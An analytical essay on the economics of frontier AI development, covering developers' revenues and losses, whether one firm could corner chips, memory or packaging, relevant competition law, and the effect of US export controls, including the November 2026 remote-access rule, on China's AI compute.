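Anthropic is now close to breaking even on its operations. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* cites an optimistic projection by the company that it would lose $5.2 billion in 2025, before depreciation and some other items, on revenue of $4.5 billion. In the second quarter of 2026 it made an operating profit of $974 million, and in the third it had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Its net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about $104 billion, mostly from changes in the accounting value of financial instruments.

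The market has also kept up with costs. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 and $105 billion in August 2026. This revenue grew about 4.5-fold a year, faster than either company's compute spending. In the free-entry model, these growth rates would leave room for more developers.

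These figures don't show whether Sutton's mechanism is at work. Spending would rise with revenue if developers were competing harder on quality, but also if they needed more chips to serve more users. Anthropic's total includes spending on both quality and serving users.

Goldstein and Salib argue that fixed costs are already small next to demand. They compare a speculative estimate of $1 billion for training GPT-5 with the more than $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025. But Denain and Wu found that final training runs are only a small part of what developers spend on research and development compute. A developer also has to pay again for each new model. Goldstein and Salib may be right that developers' losses come mainly from investment in growth rather than from past investments that failed. But if a developer can't stop investing without losing its customers, that investment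 is still a cost of staying in the market.

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much revenue a frontier developer needs. In the summer of 2026, it had revenue of about $65 billion a year and was roughly breaking even. If every frontier developer needed that much, the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, $105 billion a year, would support only one. The revenue of the whole generative AI industry, about $175 billion a year in June, would support two.

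This estimate is pessimistic because much of today's spending pays for models that will earn money later. If the industry's revenue tripled before those models went on sale, it would cover the same costs for eight developers. Whether the market can support two frontier developers or eight therefore depends heavily on continued revenue growth.

Anthropic has bet on that growth by committing about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to its filing. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) points out that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recoup such spending, and that its growth slowed in the third quarter.

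These commitments also make the cost of serving users closer to a fixed cost. A developer that has to pay for its chips whether or not it uses them has reason to accept almost any price that keeps them in use. If demand fell short of expectations, several developers in that position could start the kind of price war Bertrand's model describes.

### Who will pay for a developer's losses

A developer can survive a period of losses if someone will finance it, and lenders have done so thus far, at least with help from the developers' suppliers. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the programme.

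Investors committed $34.5 billion of this to a separate company, which buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which benefits when more of these systems are deployed, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75 per cent interest. The $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5 per cent, partly because those lenders are also last in line for repayment. Another $15.2 billion finances five data centres rented by the cloud company Fluidstack, and Google covers part of the risk that Fluidstack fails to pay its rent.

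Google lends its credit to Anthropic, which competes with its Gemini models, because it also profits from supplying Anthropic with chips. Suppliers gain from having several large customers, which works against natural monopoly. But such support favours developers that already have large revenues or powerful partners. A start-up without either would have to pay more to borrow, if it could borrow at all.

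### Why several developers remain

OpenAI is spending more than its revenue can cover. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. In August its revenue was running at a little over $40 billion a year. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of profits from other businesses, especially advertising.

Outside support also makes xAI's quick rise less encouraging for newcomers than it looks. Korinek and Vipra rightly use that rise to show that anyone willing to spend enough can enter the market. But You and Bye put annual revenue at less than $1 billion for xAI before SpaceX acquired it, and for every other dedicated model developer except OpenAI and Anthropic. There is little evidence yet that many companies near the frontier can support themselves on what they earn.

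Customers' willingness to switch has helped too. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI. Anthropic's revenue was then a small fraction of OpenAI's, but by the summer of 2026 it was higher. Part of the difference arises because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Even so, OpenAI's early lead did not lock in enough customers to keep Anthropic from growing.

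User data has also protected leading AI developers less than it protected social networks. Facebook becomes more useful to each user as others join, but a ChatGPT user gains little directly from its other users. Conversations can provide training data, though Korinek and Vipra do not consider them the main source of improvement. Goldstein and Salib argue that reinforcement learning has made user data even less important, because progress now depends on well-designed problems whose answers a computer can check. They concede that user data could matter again if models have to learn physical work, such as an electrician's, by guiding people through it.

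Several developers can also keep customers because their models differ. One model may be better at mathematics and another at writing code, and many customers pay for both. Goldstein and Salib think this could continue indefinitely. That would be less certain if one developer's general model became better at everything, since customers would then have less reason to pay for a second.

Even if high costs left only one developer at the frontier, others could still build advanced AI later. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, yet Chinese models have stayed only months behind American ones. Goldstein and Salib compare AI to a railway whose construction cost halves every eight months, so a competitor can soon lay the same track for much less. Followers could then undercut the leader on older capabilities, leaving it able to charge monopoly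 prices only for what cheaper models cannot do. A state has even less reason than a company to give up, because it can finance a developer that never makes a profit.

### Whether some market power would help

Goldstein and Salib go further and argue that a little market power may be good for innovation. A developer that expects competitors to copy its model at once has little reason to pay for the research, much like an inventor who can't get a patent. But a developer with no competitors has little reason to improve. They think today's market may be close to the best point between these extremes, because the few companies at the frontier can earn high profits for some months until cheaper models force them to innovate again.

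They credit this "sweet spot" to the work that won Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt a Nobel Prize in 2025. Aghion and Howitt's original 1992 model supports the claim that monopoly profits encourage research, but the idea that innovation peaks at a middle level of competition comes from a 2005 paper the two wrote with three colleagues. Neither work shows where that level lies for AI, so four companies at the frontier could be too many or too few.

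The argument also depends on followers catching up quickly. If catching up took five years instead of several months, the leader could charge monopoly prices for much longer and would have less reason to improve. Goldstein and Salib leave out the markets for chips and cloud computing, which they acknowledge look more concentrated. A chip or cloud supplier with market power could take the profits that are supposed to reward developers for their research.

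The disagreement matters for regulation. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek suggested that governments might have to regulate the most advanced developers like public utilities, with rules on prices, quality and access. Goldstein and Salib object that a regulator would have to decide what a good model looks like when even leading experts disagree about how to build one. If a monopoly did emerge, Goldstein and Salib would leave it alone at first.

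Faster innovation may not be desirable. Vipra and Korinek warn that competition could push developers to release unsafe models, and that a more concentrated industry might take more account of the harm its products could do. But they also warn that if much of the economy relied on one model, a single flaw could cause damage everywhere at once. Goldstein and Salib sympathize with the view that slower progress would give society time to reduce the risks of advanced AI, but treat it as a separate question from market power. A government that wanted slower progress could therefore reject their advice even if it accepted their economic analysis.

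## Whether a company could buy up what its rivals need

Even if the market has room for several AI developers, that is little help to a rival that cannot get chips. A rich enough leader might try to buy up the chips first, or the memory and packaging needed to make them, or the electricity needed to run them. Economists studied this strategy long before the AI boom, and their models show why it can work against one newcomer but fail in a growing industry with many buyers.

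### Making rivals pay more

A leader can gain from limiting its rivals' access to inputs without buying the entire supply. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared two ways to weaken a competitor. One is predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up. This costs a large firm more than a small one, and any reward comes later. The other is to raise competitors' costs. They then cut their output, so the dominant firm can immediately raise its price or win customers, even if no competitor leaves the market.

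Their model has one dominant firm and many small competitors. If demand for the product stays the same, the strategy pays when

ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + ε / [(1 − σ)·ε_s])

where ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's own average cost, ΔMC is the rise in its competitors' cost of supplying one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. When the price goes up by 1 per cent, customers buy ε per cent less and competitors supply ε_s per cent more.

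With a market share of 60 per cent, ε = 1 and ε_s = 2, the right-hand side is 0.44. So a purchase that raises competitors' costs by $1 is worthwhile if it raises the leader's by less than 44 cents.

The right-hand side is below 1 whenever customers respond to price at all, so a leader that bids up the price of chips and pays the same price as everyone else fails the test. It could pass if an earlier contract had fixed its own price.

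### Outbidding a newcomer

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist will outbid a newcomer for something the newcomer needs. They were writing about patents, but the reasoning applies to any scarce input.

Suppose a leader would earn 100 as a monopolist, but it and a rival would earn 40 each if they competed. The rival needs one lot of chips to enter, and only one lot is for sale. The rival will pay at most 40 for it. The leader can match that price and still keep 60, more than the 40 it would earn against a competitor. The leader can afford to pay more than the rival because competition lowers prices, so two firms together earn less than one monopolist.

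Suppose two lots are for sale and either would be enough for the rival. To keep the rival out, the leader has to buy both, which costs 80 and leaves it with 20. It would earn more by letting the rival in, which leaves it with 40. With three lots, buying them all would cost more than the monopoly profit.

The leader's purchases also encourage new supply. Any supplier that can produce another lot for less than 40 has a reason to do so if it expects the leader to buy it. *Competitive foreclosure* (Burguet and Sákovics, 2017) models a few large firms that compete for inputs from suppliers with limited capacity. In the model, the firms' wish to foreclose each other raises both the price of the input and the total amount they buy.

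A single seller can do even better. It knows the leader would lose 60 if the rival entered, so it can ask for almost 60. At that price the leader keeps just over 40, and nearly all the benefit of the monopoly goes to the seller.

A leader has less reason to buy up what a newcomer needs when it already has several rivals. Suppose two firms earn 40 each, and a third would leave all three with 25. The newcomer would pay up to 25 to enter, while each existing firm would pay only 15 to keep it out. The existing firms would lose 30 together, but neither has reason to pay for the other's share of the benefit. In AI, a company that blocked a newcomer would share the benefit with at least four other leading developers.

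Timing matters too, because chips come onto the market every quarter. Suppose the two lots go on sale one after the other. If the leader wins the first, it will pay 40 for the second and keep 60 before subtracting the cost of the first. It would earn 40 if it lost the first lot, so winning that lot is worth only 20 to it. The rival expects to lose the second auction if it loses the first, so it will pay up to 40 in the first, outbid the leader and enter immediately.

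Krishna (1993) showed in *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations* that the usual argument for lasting monopoly can break down when many units of capacity arrive in sequence. The result depends on when the capacity arrives and how much of it comes early. A monopoly can still emerge. Krishna (1999) found that one of two equal bidders ends up with all the capacity if payoffs in the final stage are convex, meaning that each extra unit is worth more than the one before. Scaling laws suggest the opposite pattern for chips, since each extra chip reduces a model's error by less. But payoffs could still be convex if the best model takes the whole market.

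Resale is another difficulty. Salant (1982) objected that Gilbert and Newbery had assumed that patents were not transferable. If owners can sell patents, a more efficient newcomer wins the race. One firm still ends up with the whole market, but it is no more likely to be the old monopolist than the newcomer. Companies can also resell or rent out chips, so a leader that left them idle would give up the rent that other developers would pay. SpaceX, for example, leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic even though it develops its own models.

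### OpenAI's memory agreements

AI processors depend on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply them with data. HBM is a form of DRAM, the working memory in ordinary computers. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, earned 79 per cent of the world's HBM revenue in early 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nearly $1 trillion in deals*. The American company Micron is the only other major supplier.

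When OpenAI announced partnerships with both Korean companies in October 2025, it mentioned 900,000 DRAM wafers a month. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which a manufacturer cuts chips.) TrendForce's *OpenAI's Stargate 900k DRAM Wafers Could Hit 40% of Global Output* relayed press reports that this could be up to 40 per cent of the world's production. On that reading, one developer had reserved a large share of an input that all its rivals need.

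The agreements were much weaker than that. According to OpenAI (2025), Samsung and SK Hynix planned to expand production towards 900,000 wafers a month. OpenAI's announcement included no price, firm order or claim to exclusive rights. DIGITIMES reported that the parties had signed a letter of intent. *Altman bets on Samsung, SK as AI race intensifies* (Jie, 2026) describes the figure as a production target and not a binding order.

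A year later OpenAI was still short of capacity. In September 2026 it paused new sign-ups for its most expensive ChatGPT subscription because demand exceeded what it could serve. At the end of October its chief executive, Sam Altman, met executives of both companies in South Korea and left without announcing a new memory deal, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung*. OpenAI would hardly have been so short of capacity if it had cornered the memory market.

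### Nvidia's advance purchases

Nvidia has made far larger firm commitments. Its obligations to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Of the $390 billion, $203 billion falls in the financial year ending in January 2028. Most of the recent increase covers memory purchases over several years.

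Nvidia also reserved capacity for advanced packaging, and TSMC does most of this packaging for AI chips. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead* cites a report that Nvidia had booked more than half of TSMC's main packaging capacity for 2026. According to a TrendForce analysis cited in I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race*, Nvidia saw the shortage coming and bought early, while Google was slower to secure critical components.

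Packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are the easiest inputs to corner, because hardly anyone outside AI uses them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90 per cent of both in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of the most advanced processor production. A company trying to corner processor production would also have to outbid the makers of phones and personal computers.

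Even the packaging shortage eased as TSMC expanded, after being at its worst in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. The memory shortage has lasted longer. Samsung has sold all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it will make in 2027, and SK Hynix has contracted or is negotiating to sell all it will make through 2029. SK Hynix says customers want more than twice what it can supply.

Memory prices rose 700 per cent over the year to March 2026, according to TrendForce figures cited in PC Gamer's *Report claims OpenAI spending cuts have 'hit' memory prices*. The article treats OpenAI's demand as one of several causes and suggests that panic buying may be another. TrendForce also expects the average price of HBM to rise by 121 per cent in 2027, partly because buyers are moving to a more expensive type.

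Nvidia's own costs rose too. It has been absorbing part of the increase to honour existing orders, and expects its gross margin to fall from about 75 per cent to between 71 and 72 per cent before it raises its prices. This is quite different from Salop and Scheffman's ideal case, in which the dominant firm's costs barely change. Its competitors' costs may still have risen more if they signed fewer contracts in advance, but there is no public comparison of what each designer pays.

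Memory makers are also dealing with other large buyers. Korea JoongAng Daily reported in July 2026 that Samsung had agreed to a five-year, $200 billion partnership with Broadcom, which helps Google design its chips. SK Group, the parent of SK Hynix, was pursuing deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic worth a combined $750 billion. Small chip designers that can't afford such deals are the most likely to run short of memory.

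### Exclusion or ordinary demand

A company that expects its sales to double will order more components, which leaves fewer for others even if it doesn't intend to exclude them. A few signs can help distinguish this from a deliberate attempt to exclude rivals. A buyer making such an attempt might store what it buys, pay more than the components are worth in use, or forbid the supplier to serve anyone else.

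Nvidia's purchases look mostly like ordinary demand. Nvidia told investors in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that customers' forecasts implied 100 per cent growth the following year, while its supplies would allow about 70 per cent. It also said that every cloud company it serves was using all of its Nvidia chips. Some of Nvidia's contracts fund new factories instead of taking existing capacity. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026) reports nearly $3 billion of agreements with the packaging company Amkor and investments of billions at another, SPIL.

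An arrangement in Ohio comes closer to exclusion. Nvidia has guaranteed payments for a data-centre campus that will draw about 4.25 gigawatts, and OpenAI will lease its nine buildings for 20 years. The campus can contain only Nvidia's hardware, with some exceptions, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). Nvidia could owe up to $105 billion if OpenAI fails to pay.

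Power and building sites are scarce, and Nvidia says companies often have to secure them two or three years ahead. But the exclusivity in Ohio works against other chip designers, including OpenAI itself, which is developing its own chip with Broadcom. It does little to stop other AI developers, who can look for power elsewhere in the United States or abroad.

The same distinction applies to Nvidia's component purchases. If Nvidia bought all the world's packaging and memory, Google and AMD could not make chips, but AI developers could still buy Nvidia's. They would pay more and depend on one supplier. To shut them out, Nvidia would have to stop selling to them.

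### What half a year's output would cost

Half of all the AI chips made in one year would cost a developer about $320 billion, assuming that Nvidia receives two thirds of the world's spending on AI chips. Nvidia's data-centre sales were $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, or about $430 billion a year at that pace. With the assumed share, the world total is about $645 billion. Nvidia's sales figure includes networking equipment and other processors, which a buyer would also need.

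Buying half the output would raise prices. Suppose the developer already buys a tenth of it, supply is fixed for the year, and all buyers pay the same price. Everyone else's purchases then have to fall from 90 per cent of the total to 50. If a 1 per cent price rise reduces their purchases by 1 per cent, the price has to rise by 80 per cent. If it reduces them by 2 per cent, the price has to rise by about 34 per cent.

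| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Half of one year's chips at October 2026 prices | $320 billion |
| The same chips if other buyers respond strongly to price | $430 billion |
| The same chips if other buyers respond less strongly | $580 billion |
| Buildings, power and cooling to run them | A further $160 billion |

The last row uses an estimate by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $60 billion, including $40 billion for Nvidia. The developer could avoid the cost of building data centres by leaving the chips in a warehouse. But if performance per dollar keeps improving by 49 per cent a year, stored chips lose about a third of their normal value each year.

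For comparison, OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Nvidia expected the five largest hyperscalers to have combined capital spending of nearly $800 billion. No developer could pay for the plan out of its own revenue. Google might be able to raise the money, but it would have to keep raising more, because Nvidia expects its sales to grow by 75 per cent in its next financial year.

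The delay would be short. If other developers' compute fell in proportion to their chip purchases, they would have five ninths of what they would otherwise have had. With effective compute growing 14-fold a year, that would put them less than three months further behind. Repeating the purchase every year would maintain this delay but not lengthen it. The leader would gain more from using the chips than from keeping them from rivals, since five times as much compute is worth about seven months of progress at the same rate.

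A leader that bought half the world's output also could not choose which buyers go without. A rival that needs a tenth of the output could still get it from the remaining half by outbidding film studios, banks and smaller developers. To be sure of stopping that rival, the leader would have to buy nearly all of the output.

### Why suppliers want many buyers

A supplier that helped one customer drive out the others would later have to negotiate with that customer alone. Nvidia has particular reason to avoid this, because its largest customers are designing their own chips. It is trying to find more buyers, and expects about half of its data-centre business to come from customers other than the hyperscalers.

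Nvidia has invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers. It also helps small cloud companies find lenders, who usually insist that a data centre rent all its capacity to one large tenant for many years. Nvidia guarantees the cloud company a minimum revenue on part of the site and receives a share of any revenue above that. This leaves more capacity for developers that cannot sign such a long lease.

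These investments could also lead Nvidia to favour some customers. Up to $105 billion depends on OpenAI's payments, so Nvidia has a reason to want OpenAI to succeed and could deliver to it first in a shortage. Nvidia says it will support another leading developer's borrowing for nearly two gigawatts of capacity. This reduces its dependence on OpenAI but may leave companies outside both arrangements worse off.

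### Cloud owners who compete with their customers

Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent compute to developers whose models compete with their own. Salop and Scheffman describe how a company that supplies its competitors can gain from a price squeeze, in which it charges them more for the input, gives up some profit on those sales and earns it back on the final product. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Corrigan (2025) argues that the big technology companies have the means and the motive to stifle AI competitors, partly through their control of computing.

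Whether a cloud company has enough motive to refuse a rival AI developer depends on what the developer would do next. If Google refused to serve Anthropic, and Anthropic moved to Amazon, Google would lose the rental income and gain few customers for its own model. Refusing would be profitable only if the other cloud companies were full or also refused. A general chip shortage makes that more likely. It also reduces the income lost by refusing, since a cloud company with a waiting list can rent the same chips to someone else.

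The largest exclusive arrangement has loosened. Microsoft was OpenAI's only cloud supplier until January 2025, when it accepted a right of first refusal on new capacity instead. It gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI had a strong reason to seek other suppliers because it needed more compute than one could easily provide.

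A developer that depends on a cloud company's investment is less free to switch providers, even if its contract lets it buy computing elsewhere. Federal Trade Commission staff found that the partnerships they examined required developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud services.

### What competition law forbids

American law forbids a company to monopolise a market by excluding competitors, but it does not forbid large purchases. In an article on the Cato Institute's website, Thomas Krattenmaker and Steven Salop propose judging alleged exclusion by asking whether it significantly raises competitors' costs and, if so, whether it lets the company raise its own prices above the competitive level. A purchase that hurts a rival but leaves plenty of competition would pass this test.

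Salop (2005), in *Anticompetitive Overbuying by Power Buyers*, distinguishes two reasons a company may buy too much of an input. It may want to drive out other buyers so that it can later pay suppliers less, or it may want to raise its competitors' costs and charge customers more. In a presentation to the US Justice Department, Salop said that storing unused inputs was the most worrying sign of a company trying to drive out other buyers.

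The US Supreme Court set a demanding standard for such claims in *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007). Ross-Simmons, a sawmill, accused its much larger competitor Weyerhaeuser of overpaying for logs to keep it from getting enough wood. The court threw out a jury's verdict in the sawmill's favour. It ruled that the sawmill had to prove Weyerhaeuser paid so much for logs that it lost money on the lumber, and that it was likely to recover the loss later. That test would be awkward to apply to AI developers, because several of them lose money while they grow, and a loss alone would not show that a developer was trying to shut out rivals.

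Exclusive contracts and refusals to supply are riskier than large orders, especially for a company that already dominates its market. The European Union bars dominant companies from abusing their position. But the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds that its members have taken little enforcement action over AI compute so far, although some investigations are under way. It warns that partnerships can fall below the thresholds at which authorities review mergers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and at Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and concluded that none qualified for a merger investigation.

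Competition law can reopen a market that a company has closed. Corrigan cites a 1956 settlement that required the telephone monopoly AT&T to license more than 7,800 patents for free. Economists credit the settlement with a 15 per cent rise in later inventions outside telecommunications. But the remedy may come too late for the competitor. Ross-Simmons closed its mill in 2001, six years before the Supreme Court ruled, and an AI developer that lost its chips for even one year could fall several model generations behind.

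## How states deny rivals chips, and how much delay it causes

A government can restrict a rival's access to chips without outbidding anyone, and competition law does not prevent this. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022. In November 2026 it extended the restrictions to computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

### Where a state can cut the supply

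ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, the most advanced machines for printing chip circuits, and it does not ship them to China. It still sells some older machines there and expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. A Chinese toolmaker announced a much less advanced machine in 2023, but nobody has put it to use.

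China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, therefore has to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep that twofold advantage until 2030. A state can withhold machines from a rival's factories and stop TSMC from making chips for the rival's designers, and the United States does both.

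A state can also withhold high-bandwidth memory, which has only three major suppliers, two in South Korea and one in the United States. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has started producing HBM3, a generation the Korean companies began shipping in 2022. Only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

Nvidia dominates chip design, and a state can forbid it from selling its best chips to the state's rivals. But a rule on finished chips has to set a technical limit, and a designer can make a new chip that falls just below it.

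Rented computing power is the hardest to withhold. A Chinese developer can train a model on chips in Malaysia without any hardware entering China. To prevent this, the United States has to control how foreign companies use chips they bought legally.

The United States reaches foreign companies mainly through the foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for certain goods that companies make abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, added two versions of the rule in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

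### American controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them (BIS, *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). The limits covered both a chip's arithmetic speed and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia then sold China versions with slower data exchange, the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them before BIS banned them in October 2023.

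Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed. China bought about 1.5 million of them by April 2025. That equals only 224,000 H100-equivalents, but this measure understates how useful the chips are for running models.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its 2022 and 2023 controls as a way to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture those critical for military advantage. New rules in December 2024 covered high-bandwidth memory for the first time. They aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and to impair its domestic chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

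Chinese companies stockpiled foreign high-bandwidth memory before the controls on it took effect. Epoch AI estimates that they accumulated more than ten million stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. It expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026, so stockpiling will have delayed part of the controls' effect by two years.

In January 2025, BIS introduced extra checks for chip manufacturers and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The United States began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 but relented in July. China then restricted H20 imports itself. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced its presumption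 of refusal for such sales with case-by-case review. Chips bound for China would first pass through the United States for testing and incur a 25 per cent tariff there, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

Chinese companies could not avoid the controls by buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, because a licence requirement dating from 2023 covers those subsidiaries wherever they are. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But Chinese companies could still rent computing time, and they did so from data centres in Southeast Asia that had bought the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced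 AI chips.

### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

BIS released its remote access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies to data centres in any foreign country, and linked sites count together towards it.

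The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. That is far too few to train a frontier model, and the limit is low enough to also cover large deployments that only run models.

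The rule also applies to chips a data centre already owns. Operators above the limit had 90 days to get a licence, and BIS later set the deadline at 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Renting through an intermediary does not avoid the requirement. Neither does paying someone else to do the training, since the rule covers remote access used to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers must ask about a data centre's customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

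Shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, though ChinaTalk reports an exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States. The rule also stops manufacturers from certifying for themselves that they can make advanced chips for Chinese designers. TSMC and Samsung have since begun pausing shipments to some Chinese customers.

BIS may not have the legal authority to control remote access to chips. It used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS also supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, apparently assuming it lacked that power. BIS now argues that its 2023 rule already covered such rentals. If a court preferred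 the earlier interpretation, BIS would need Congress to authorize the control.

### Where China's compute comes from

Chinese developers get compute from domestic chips, legal imports, chips that reach China in violation of export controls, and rented capacity abroad. The table compares ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate with a later Institute for Progress estimate that combines figures from Hindustan Times and ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

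| Source | ChinaTalk, April 2026 (H100-equivalents) | Institute for Progress, later in 2026 (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 million | Included in the next row |
| Domestic chips | Up to about 0.95 million | About 2.7 million, with legal imports |
| Diverted chips | 0.45 million | About 0.9 million |
| Rented abroad | More than a third of the total | 1.0 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 4.6 million |

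The figures for domestic chips come from subtracting the other sources from the total, so any errors in those sources' figures carry over. Legal imports are the best documented, because the sellers publish accounts. Estimates of diverted chips are much less certain. If the top of the range in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is correct, most of the compute inside China had arrived illegally.

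ChinaTalk's revised estimate, from November, is that rented capacity makes up about a fifth of China's compute but a third of the compute that developers can use to train the most advanced models. The second share is higher because overseas data centres group their chips in much larger clusters than most Chinese ones do. ChinaTalk puts the rented clusters at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. If that is a fifth of the total, China's whole supply is about six million, more than either estimate in the table. ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative.

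ChinaTalk found that three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at locations linked to Chinese tenants. A regulator can watch three sites far more easily than thousands of small shipments, but smaller or better hidden rentals would not show up in that count.

The rule also affects expansion plans. Before it came out, the Institute for Progress expected China's rented compute to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, almost as much compute as China rents in total. BIS returned the applications without a decision.

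### Months of compute and months of capability

ChinaTalk measures how long the rule delays Chinese companies in reaching a given level of compute. Its model counts chips in China and chips rented abroad, but only in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, because frontier training requires large clusters.

ChinaTalk's main estimate is that the rule causes six months of delay by the end of 2028. In its model, every ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little more than a month, so six months corresponds to stopping roughly half. The share the rule will stop is the largest unknown and accounts for about half the spread in the results.

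A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Suppose Chinese developers lost all their rented clusters, which make up a third of their frontier compute. If their compute would otherwise grow 1.9-fold a year, as the Institute for Progress forecast for 2027, they would need 12 · ln(1.5)/ln(1.9), or about 7.6 months, to make up the loss. ChinaTalk's model implies that complete enforcement would cause a longer delay, of more than ten months. One likely reason is that rented capacity would have grown faster than the rest.

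Enforcement is far from certain. BIS will decide on licences case by case and has not published its criteria. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems needs no licence. The company that runs the two largest Johor sites earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. ByteDance's main business is recommending videos, so BIS would have to find out whether the chips are ranking videos or training a language model. The rule does not yet cover data centres in the United States, although ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it, and ChinaTalk is unsure that the department will.

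Six months of compute delay would cause a shorter delay in capability, because methods keep improving while the rival waits for chips. Let g_c be the yearly growth of the rival's physical compute and g_a the yearly gain from better methods. A compute delay of D months leaves the rival with less compute by a factor of g_c^(D/12). Its effective compute grows by a factor of g_c·g_a each year, so it makes up the shortfall in

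d = D · ln(g_c) / ln(g_c·g_a)

months. With compute growing 1.9-fold a year and methods improving 2.8-fold, a compute delay of six months becomes a capability delay of 2.3 months. If methods improve tenfold a year, it becomes 1.3 months.

This formula assumes that losing chips does not slow the rival's own research. Experiments also need compute, so the real delay could be longer. If methods stopped improving, the two delays would be equal.

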